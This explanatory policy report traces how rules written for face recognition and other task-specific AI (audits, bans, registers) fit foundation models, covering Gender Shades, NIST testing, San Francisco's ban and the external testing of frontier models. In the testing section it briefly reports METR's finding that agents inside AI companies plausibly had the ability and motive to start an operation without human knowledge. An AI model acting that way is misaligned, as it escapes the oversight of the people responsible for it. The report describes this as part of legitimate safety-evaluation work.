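# What Governing the Deep-Learning Wave Taught Policymakers About Foundation Models

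## What the deep-learning wave was and what its rules took for granted

The deep-learning wave was the spread, from about 2012 to 2020, of AI systems that each did one task, such as matching faces or ranking job applicants. Police forces, employers, lenders and welfare offices adopted them. Some of the systems worked badly or unfairly, and governments responded with bans, impact assessments, audits, public registers and rights of appeal. Many of those rules were only a few years old when companies began selling foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other people can adapt to many tasks. Today's chat assistants run on such models. Legislators have since had to decide what to keep from the earlier rules, and the answer depends partly on how engineers build the two kinds of system.

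### A face matcher and a chat assistant

Deep-learning software learns a task from examples. A deep network passes data through many layers of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them to make the outputs more accurate. Engineers once had to write by hand the logic that turned an image's raw pixels into useful features. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) describes how deep networks trained on the pixels themselves did much better, as AlexNet clearly showed in 2012 on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

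A task-specific system, meaning one built and tested for one defined task, starts from data that already contain the task: inputs, each paired with the right answer. Take a face matcher. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described one that they had built at Google from between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people, with a label saying whose face each image showed. Their network turns a face into a list of 128 numbers, so that every face becomes a point in a space. Training uses the images in threes: a photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of somebody else. The network *f* should satisfy

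‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Two pictures of the same person should lie closer together than pictures of two different people, by at least a margin α, which the Google team set at 0.2. Whenever a set of three pictures breaks this rule, training adjusts the network's connections slightly.

The finished system outputs a single number for any two faces, the distance between them. The operator picks a threshold and treats any pair closer than that as the same person. A higher threshold misses fewer true matches but accepts more false ones.

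Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on about one million images of people who did not appear in the training data. They counted how often it wrongly accepted two different people as the same person and how often it correctly matched two images of the same person. FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set of photographs from the web, and 95.12% of the time on a test set of YouTube videos. Such scores hold only for the kind of picture tested, so a police force with grainy camera footage would need its own test. It can run one because everybody agrees on what a right answer looks like.

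A chat assistant that accepts images begins with no such task. Its developer first collects enormous quantities of text and pictures and trains a network to predict parts of that material, such as a hidden word or the next word in a sentence. Nobody has to label anything, because the answers are already in the material. Engineers call this self-supervised learning, and they call the long first stage of training that uses it pretraining. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) treats self-supervision as perhaps the most distinctive feature of these models. To fill gaps well in arbitrary sentences, the network builds an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do.

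There are two ways to adapt a pretrained model to a particular job. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. Developers also use it to reward answers that people prefer. Prompting means describing the task in ordinary words, with no further training. Bommasani and colleagues, who introduced the term "foundation model", give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It could take on a new task from a written description, an ability its developers had neither trained it for nor anticipated.

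So a one-sentence prompt is enough to make a chat assistant compare faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed pairs of faces to 27 openly available models that accept images and asked each whether the two pictures were of the same person. The best general model averaged 81.10% across six tests on which guessing scores 50%, while a purpose-built matcher averaged 97.31%. A model fine-tuned on faces reached 73.99%, compared with 72.10% for the same size of model from the family it came from. The study excluded commercial models because of licence terms on the photographs, so it did not test the strongest assistants.

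Vision-language models have improved quickly at a neighbouring task, detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models, giving each the same four labelled examples in the prompt. In July 2026 two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, beat the average young adult. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

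The assistant a person opens on a phone includes more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, illustrates this with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. EU law calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model", and part of its definition is that the model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

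### Which products caused alarm, and what governments did

The years of the wave produced a handful of cases that policymakers kept coming back to.

- 2015: Google's researchers published FaceNet, one of several face matchers from those years that scored above 97% on the standard public test.
- 2016: The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had given to over 10,000 people arrested in one Florida county. As *Algorithmic fairness* relates, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a wrong higher-risk label. In the same year France legislated for explanations of algorithmic decisions by public bodies.
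- 2018: Researchers found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made more errors on darker-skinned women. The EU's data-protection regulation took effect, with rights for people subject to automated decisions.
- 2019: San Francisco barred its own departments from using face recognition, and Canada's federal government issued a directive on automated decisions.
- 2020: Facebook settled a face-recognition suit for $550 million under an Illinois biometric-privacy law of 2008. Microsoft, Amazon and IBM paused or ended sales of face recognition to police. Portland, Oregon, extended a ban to private organisations in public spaces.

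A 2020 commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, follows the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in dividing the reaction into two stages. Computer scientists first asked how to make the tools more accurate and less biased. Advocates and critics then asked why anyone was using them at all. Lawmakers responded to the first question with audits and to the second with bans.

The fullest early count of what governments did is the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), which drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. It sorts them into eight kinds:

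- principles and guidelines with no binding force
- bans and temporary moratoria
- public transparency, including registers such as those of Amsterdam and Helsinki, where residents can look up the systems their city uses
- impact assessments, structured reviews of a system's likely effects that an agency carries out before using it
- audits and inspections, among them tests of whether a system's results differ by race or sex
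- independent oversight bodies
- rights to a hearing and to appeal
- conditions in purchasing contracts

Most of the agencies had acted through voluntary measures or executive decrees that had no basis in statute. The count covers only public bodies, mostly in Europe and North America, so it leaves out rules for private employers and nearly everything in China.

### Many of the "algorithms" were simple scores

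Many of the systems these policies covered contained no deep network. COMPAS, the most disputed of them, dates from the 1990s. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version of COMPAS converts answers to 137 questions, some about a defendant's friends and parents, into a score from 1 to 10. US courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, yet its owner keeps the formula secret. *Psychological AI* points out that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the formula is a simple weighted sum or something more complex.

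A predictive system need not be elaborate. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, researchers fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS data. This decades-old statistical formula adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 64% for members of the public who learned after each guess whether they had been correct.

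Rule-writers knew that simple tools could do harm, and most of their rules covered them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists rules-based systems and regression alongside neural networks. This breadth made it harder to tell what the rules covered. Different policies referred to "algorithms", "automated decision systems" or "data science", and the 2021 study found officials confused about whether the rules applied to their own software. Despite the publicity around deep learning, much early regulation was about decisions that a computer made or influenced, however simple the software.

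### Four things the early rules took for granted

The rules tended to rest on the same four assumptions whether the tool was a deep network or a points-based score. Few of the rules state these assumptions explicitly.

- The purpose is known: whoever builds or buys the system can name its task before anyone uses it.
- Performance can be tested: there are cases with known right answers, and results on them show how the system will do in service.
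- One organisation answers for the system: a regulator can find a single agency, employer or vendor that understands it and has the power to change it.
- The system stays the same between reviews: an assessment from launch day remains true until somebody deliberately alters the system.

All four assumptions are nearly explicit in the Canadian directive, which makes one senior official responsible for each programme's system and calls for tests before launch and a new assessment when the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* does not count security patches and light retraining as changes that bring an older system within the rules.

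These assumptions were reasonable for a face matcher. The buyer knows that its purpose is to match faces. Wang and colleagues note that tests of such systems have an obvious target, cover a bounded range of inputs and are reproducible, though they grant that technical and institutional difficulties remain. The seller and buyer often develop the system together, so both can foresee the harm it might do. Unless it is retrained, a matcher will also compute the same distance between the same two photographs a year later.

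### From developer to deployer

The developer is whoever builds a model or system; the term in EU law is "provider". The deployer is whoever uses it on others or in its own work, such as an employer or a police force. Wang and colleagues add two roles that can come between them. An adapter fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model for a particular field, and an integrator builds the model into a product and so shapes how people encounter it.

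Suppose a bank wants to check that a new customer is the person in the passport photograph. If it uses a face matcher, it buys the software from the firm that trained it, so only two companies are involved. With a foundation model, one company might train the model, a second fine-tune it on identity documents, and a third build it into an app, with written instructions and filters, for the bank's customers. The bank may never deal with the first company. It could also involve fewer companies by taking a ready-made assistant and writing the prompt itself, which means doing some of the third company's work.

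Writers and statutes don't always use these words the same way. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, uses "deployer" for the firm that builds the model into a service and "regulated user" for the business that finally uses it. Under EU law, a deployer can also take on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a system.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" when it supplies something another needs for its AI work, and "downstream" when it receives it. Starting from 36 developers of foundation models, they searched news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026 and found about 9,700 linked organisations. Many have several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. User data also flows back upstream to improve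 the models, so Cen and colleagues prefer to call the supply chain a network. Their map is densest around the big developers, where the search began, and omits private deals.

### What a rule attaches to

When several organisations and products are involved, a legislator has to choose what to regulate. Wang and colleagues distinguish the regulatory target, the thing a rule attaches to, from the regulatory objective, the outcome the rule is meant to bring about. Two laws with the same objective, such as fewer wrongful arrests, can have different targets. One might forbid police to search for faces, targeting a use. Another might set conditions on the decision to arrest, the matching model, or the company that develops the model.

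An application-specific rule covers a named use of AI, such as hiring or police face searches. A model-level rule covers models with a certain property, however people use them. One such property is the amount of computation used in training, and a compute threshold is the amount above which legal duties begin. Many product-safety laws are based on a product's intended purpose, which is the use its developer declares.

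A technology-neutral law addresses conduct or harm without naming a particular technology. Data-protection law is the standard example, because its duties apply to personal data in a card index as well as in a neural network. A technology-specific rule targets a particular technical method or kind of product.

A law's target does not determine whether the law is technology-neutral. San Francisco's ban targets a use but is technology-specific because it names face recognition. Canada's directive targets a kind of decision and covers almost any tool that makes or supports it. According to the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive's title reflects an intent to regulate the automation of one type of decision, whatever the technology.

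## Public audits of face recognition, 2018 to 2019, and the testing of foundation models

By 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, were among the companies selling software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. None of the three published its product's accuracy on the standard tests, so Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured the products' accuracy themselves in *Gender Shades*. Campaigners against police face recognition soon cited the results, as did then-Senator Kamala Harris in letters to the FBI and other federal agencies.

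### A test set made of parliamentarians

The existing photograph collections could not show whether face recognition software works equally well for everyone. Labeled Faces in the Wild, the public test set Google had used to test FaceNet, was 77.5% male and 83.5% white by one estimate. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two other standard collections by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other.

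Buolamwini and Gebru built a dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six parliaments had a high share of women, and the African and Nordic countries sit near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits are easy to classify because people face the camera in fairly steady light, so the researchers expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

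Three people labelled the portraits for sex and skin type. For skin type, they used the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin-cancer risk, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, so a labelling mistake of one step would seldom put a portrait in the wrong group. They used two sex labels because the products offered only two.

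In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through all three services. The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company that quoted only the last column could have called its product ready for market. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of the mistakes.

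The African portraits tended to have lower resolution than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not settle the cause, and skin colour itself might matter less than face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

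### Going back to the same companies

The disclosure procedure resembled the one in computer security, where researchers warn a vendor of a flaw before they publish it. The three companies received a version of the paper without company names on 19 December 2017, and the version that named them came out in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

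In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the overall rate by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.52 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and only from 34.4 to 16.71 at IBM.

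They also tested two companies that the first audit left out, Amazon and Kairos. Overall error rates were 8.66% for Amazon and 6.60% for Kairos. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 31.37% and 22.50%, while neither company's software made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was not far below those of IBM and Face++ fifteen months earlier.

This contrast suggests that naming companies made them act, but it is weak evidence by itself. Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software on the portraits in 2017, so nobody knows whether either had already improved. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first audit, which makes it a poor example of a company that had felt no pressure. The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their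 updates. Kairos released a new algorithm that October, and its chief executive said the research had inspired it, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*.

### The US government tests recognition itself

Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising the person. A sex classifier assigns a photograph to one of two fixed categories, while a face matcher compares two photographs. The US standards agency, NIST, complained that people were citing *Gender Shades* as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, although Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested any recognition software.

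NIST ran the missing test in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which put 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Developers had submitted the algorithms voluntarily, and some were prototypes not yet for sale.

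The NIST team counted two kinds of error separately. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Most operators set one match threshold for everyone, so an algorithm can keep its false negatives low for every group and still produce far more false positives for some groups than for others. A study that reports only one of the two rates would miss this.

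False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor below 3. At a hundredfold difference, a system that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one country would wrongly match one in 1,000 from another. With the immigration photographs, false-positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. With US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. Several algorithms from China had low false-positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, though Grother and colleagues did not study causes.

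The practical effect of a gap depends on how an operator uses the software. A phone's owner who is wrongly rejected can try again, but a visa applicant whom a fraud check wrongly matches to somebody else can be detained or deported. Police investigators often switch the threshold off and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces, say 50, so the software always returns candidates and a person has to choose among them. Grother and colleagues did not test how well people choose, and they used no surveillance video or photographs from the internet.

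SIA (2020), the security industry's trade association, concluded from the same results that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the press had reported. This is partly right. The most accurate algorithms made few errors of any kind, and the NIST team could not detect any difference in false positives for a handful of search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. But most of the algorithms tested showed the large differences, and a police force or border agency generally uses just one algorithm. Grother and colleagues therefore told owners to find out how their own algorithm performs, preferably on their own images.

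### Why these audits worked

Each product had one task, which stayed the same throughout the test. The right answers were known in advance, from parliamentary websites in one case and government records in the other. Anyone could repeat the calculations and get the same result.

Buolamwini and Gebru also needed no special permission, because they used the three services as any software firm building an app would. But auditors who use a product in ways its owner does not advertise risk breaking the terms of service, or even US computer-crime law.

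The companies also had reputations to protect, and they appeared in the same table as their competitors. Earlier audits had often hidden vendors' names or singled out one company. With several named at once, each had reason to fear that a rival would fix its product first. No law in 2018 required Microsoft or IBM to act, though New York City later required a similar comparison between groups for hiring software.

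### The same test on a chat assistant

Suppose an auditor repeated the 2017 test on a chat assistant that accepts images. The old services took a photograph and returned "male" or "female", but the new auditor would also have to write a question. The assistant's answer can change with the wording of that question or with a few worked examples in the prompt. The company that runs the assistant will usually have added its own instructions, which are often hidden and which it can rewrite at any time. If the assistant declines to answer or replies with a paragraph of caveats, the auditor has to decide whether to count that as a mistake.

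A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word can change the rest of the answer. An auditor can repeat each question many times and report an average, but that average applies only to that wording and that version of the product.

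Tools add more variation. A product may let the model search the web, run programs or pass the photograph to a purpose-built face matcher, and the score then measures the whole combination. An agent is a model that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with the result of each step feeding into the next. A small early mistake can change the later steps, or the agent may notice and correct it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests frontier models, calls the behaviour of agents "fundamentally harder to predict, verify, or contain". A model will also seem less capable to a tester who supplies poor tools than to a customer who supplies good ones.

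Fine-tuning changes a model, so earlier test results may no longer hold, even on tasks that the new training did not target. If a firm fine-tunes a model for identity documents, its customers get a version that the original testers never saw. Developers also often keep training a model after sending a copy to outside testers.

A capability score is a poor guide to real use. It is the share of chosen tasks on which a model succeeded with the prompts and tools its testers gave it. Test tasks tend to have clear instructions and checkable answers, while a real user may leave out relevant facts and act on the reply without checking it. The training data may also have contained some of the test questions. NIST wanted each owner of a face matcher to test it on the owner's own images, even though the software had only one task. A foundation model's developer cannot run such a test for every deployer,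 since it does not know most of them or what they will ask the model to do.

Many outside testers instead ask whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into computers or help make a biological weapon. One success under favourable conditions is informative, but a failure is less so, because better prompts or tools might have led to success.

### Who tests foundation models, and with whose permission

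The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and ten other countries have since founded similar bodies. The institute tests new models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill. The institute has not asked for a rule-making role, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any aim to "mandate requirements for frontier developers".

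Politics can also affect access that depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House wanted the US government to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph newspaper, reports that by mid-October the administration had dropped its request that developers hold back unreleased models.

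The American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the resulting worries about the centre's independence. In August 2026 the White House also finalised a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. Companies take part by choice, as Stanciuc notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what counts as passing.

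The best-known private tester is METR, a non-profit that measures how much a model can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them.

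Outside testers have gained deeper access to AI models. In 2024 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reported that Google DeepMind had given outside testers only a safety-trained version of its model and had not let them fine-tune it. Testers with such limited access can miss abilities that the safety training hides. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information on how staff used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small operation without human knowledge, which it could not have learned as an ordinary customer.

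Testers still get little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain mistakes.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
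| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biology risks) | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for these developers suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Of the cases in the table, only GPT-5 comes close, because METR first received a version four weeks before release. Apollo Research had so little time with Claude Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal assessment. Many developers disclose no testing period, so the typical period could be longer or shorter than these cases suggest.

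### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model, states what the model is for and reports its accuracy for different groups of people. The format suits a sex classifier because its maker can name the intended use and report accuracy in a table like the one in *Gender Shades*.

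Developers of foundation models now publish much longer documents, which many call system cards because they cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. These contain test scores, results on dangerous abilities and sometimes summaries of what outside testers found. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project turns them into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence and look for gaps. The breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues wanted is now mostly missing from these documents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, a field that includes fairness and privacy.

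The developer decides what goes into a system card. To compare companies, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each one on 100 questions, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data or gives outsiders enough detail to rerun its risk tests. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size.

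Some of the fall is due to the method, because the researchers replaced many of the questions in 2025 and made several harder. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. But some companies did withdraw information, including AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

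The index names and ranks companies, much as Raji and Buolamwini did, and at first this led them to disclose more. In 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. The effect did not last. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little to gain from reaching the top. The index also measures only disclosure, so a high score does not show that a model is safe or accurate.

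### Whether audits only fix the benchmark

Critics of public audits object that a company can improve its score without improving its product. IBM's response to *Gender Shades* gives them some support. The company repeated the audit on its own version of the test and reported a 3.46% error rate for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which the software was more than 99% confident.

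Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that the companies might have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, since the paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the collection. Improvement at guessing sex may not carry over to face matching, where NIST found large differences between groups more than a year later. NIST's tests had a similar weakness. Developers who entered them were mainly trying to lower false negatives overall. NIST had been sending them figures on differences between groups since 2017 but was not sure that many had acted on them.

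The repairs could also cause harm. To make its training data more varied, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this use.

The companies probably did improve their products at the task the auditors had tested. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the portraits to any company before the second test, so no company could simply train on them. The audited companies' errors fell overall as well as for darker-skinned women, which is what better training data would produce. NIST's results also support this, since the more accurate algorithms tended to have smaller differences between groups and a few developers had removed the measurable gap in false positives. But the audits gave the companies little reason to look at anything beyond the tested task.

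The objection applies more strongly to tests of foundation models. Much of their training text comes from the web, where many test questions and their answers also appear, so a model may have been trained on the questions it is tested on. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its tests. Keeping the questions private would help, as keeping the portraits private did in 2018. But a tester who uses a closed model through the developer's service has to send the questions to the developer's computers, and needs the developer's consent to test the model before release.

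## Face-recognition bans and company moratoria

An audit can measure how often a face-recognition system is wrong, which helps its maker improve it. But many opponents of police face recognition objected even to accurate systems, because they thought these would let the police track anyone through a city. They asked local governments to ban police use of the technology, and San Francisco was the first American city to do so.

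### San Francisco's ordinance of 2019

The ban is a single subsection of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019), a 22-page law. The supervisors, who are the city's legislators, passed the law ten to one on 21 May 2019 and confirmed it on 4 June, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. Most of it concerns surveillance equipment in general, such as licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and crime-forecasting software. A department that wants such equipment must write an impact report, get the supervisors to approve a policy on its use, and then publish a yearly account of how it used the equipment.

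Face recognition has no such path to approval. The supervisors found that its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and made it unlawful for any department to obtain, keep, access or use it, or to use information obtained from it. The definition covers any automated or partly automated process that uses a face to help identify a person or verify that they are who they claim to be. Software that only guesses a person's sex, the kind Buolamwini and Gebru audited, does neither and probably falls outside the ban.

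The ban covered the police and almost every other part of city government. The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt themselves by certifying in writing that they needed a particular tool for an investigation or prosecution. The ban did not apply to the federally regulated parts of the airport and port. Businesses and residents could still use face recognition, and MIT Technology Review called regulating those uses "a thornier problem". A department that received a face match without asking for it did not violate the ban, provided it logged the event in its annual report.

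The supervisors dropped a draft clause that would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanour, which left lawsuits as the main means of enforcement. Anyone could ask a court to order the city to comply, but only after giving it 30 days to correct the problem. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor who cast the only dissenting vote, worried about "politicizing these decisions", the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported.

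### Why city iPhones became unlawful

City staff then listed the technology they already owned. According to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*, which draws on reporting by Wired, they found that the city's iPhones were now illegal because Apple's Face ID unlocks a phone by verifying its owner's face. Switching the feature off did not help, because the ban covered possession as well as use. The ordinance exempted phones from its definition of surveillance technology, but the face-recognition subsection applied regardless of the rest of the chapter.

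The inventory also turned up a more serious tool, a police system for searching mugshots by face. The ban's sponsor, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, had not known about it, and police staff hurried to disable it.

The supervisors amended the law on 17 December 2019 by eleven votes to none. Under San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), a department may keep a product that includes face recognition if all of these hold:

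- the manufacturer installed the feature as standard
- the department did not acquire the product for that feature
- nobody can delete the feature
- the department needs the product's other functions for essential city work
- the department does not use the feature.

For a new purchase, officials must also find in writing that the product is unavailable without face recognition. Each department that owns such products must certify its compliance every year. Techdirt read the amendment as permitting face unlocking on phones, but the last condition rules that out, so an employee may carry a city iPhone but must unlock it some other way.

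Two other changes in the amendment attracted less notice. The law now bans face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", which a lawyer might read as not covering searches that another agency runs on its own computers. The police department has not relied on that reading. The amendment also let people sue only if a violation affected them and the city had failed to correct it within 30 days, though it is hard to see how a city would correct a search that an officer has already run.

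The supervisors wanted to stop police surveillance, but they wrote a rule about a technology that was by then standard in consumer electronics. Low (2020) reposted a Recode article that made the same point about national law. Senator Jeff Merkley told Recode that he became interested in regulating face recognition when he saw how quickly his iPhone's Photos app could pick out members of his family.

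### Other cities follow, and some reverse course

By May 2024, 21 cities or counties in 11 states, along with the state of Vermont, had voted to prohibit police use of face recognition, according to a Security Industry Association count cited in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The table lists the main decisions, including the reversals.

| Date | Place | Decision |
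|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Somerville, Massachusetts | Bans use by the city |
| July 2019 | Oakland, California | Bans use by the city |
| January 2020 | California | Three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras begins |
| June 2020 | Austin, Texas | Bans use by the city, with exceptions for imminent danger |
| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon | Bans use by the city and by private organisations in places open to the public |
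| December 2020 | New Orleans | Bans police use |
| July 2021 | Virginia | Local police need the legislature's permission |
| July 2022 | Virginia | Replaces that rule with conditions on use |
| July 2022 | New Orleans | Allows searches for listed violent crimes |
| January 2023 | California | Body-camera ban expires |

Portland's rule was the broadest. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, and a business association asked it to exempt airlines, banks, hotels, shops and others, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. The city granted an exception only for organisations that need face recognition to comply with another law.

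Virginia replaced a near-ban with a performance standard within a year. Its 2022 law lets local police use an algorithm if it has found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test and its results vary little between demographic groups. The 98% threshold limits missed matches, but the large differences NIST had found between groups were in false positives, which only the vaguer requirement of little variation addresses.

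### How police got around the bans

The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials acknowledged that the police could still get face-recognition results from somebody else. They were Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and programs run by another government body. Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition," and voted for the ban under protest.

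Police and civil-liberties lawyers sometimes interpret the same ban differently. Northampton's police chief said her officers could use face-recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that the city's ordinance contained no exceptions and forbade spending any resources on face recognition, including staff time.

San Francisco's first known case came in 2020, when police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, sent back a name its software had found. The centre runs a face search on every identification request and does not consider itself bound by the city's ban. San Francisco police said officers had already recognised the man.

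MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, later counted how often officers in two cities with bans had requested face-recognition searches. San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches in 2020 and 2021, and none produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance and nobody had authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city, and the spokesman would not say whether any officer did.

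In Austin, officers received at least 13 sets of results from the police in Leander, a nearby suburb, between May 2022 and January 2024. In at least six cases, Austin officers had explicitly asked for the search. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the web. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives passed his name around. Some of the searches seem to have succeeded. After one, an Austin officer wrote back "That's him!" about a man whom prosecutors later charged with aggravated assault.

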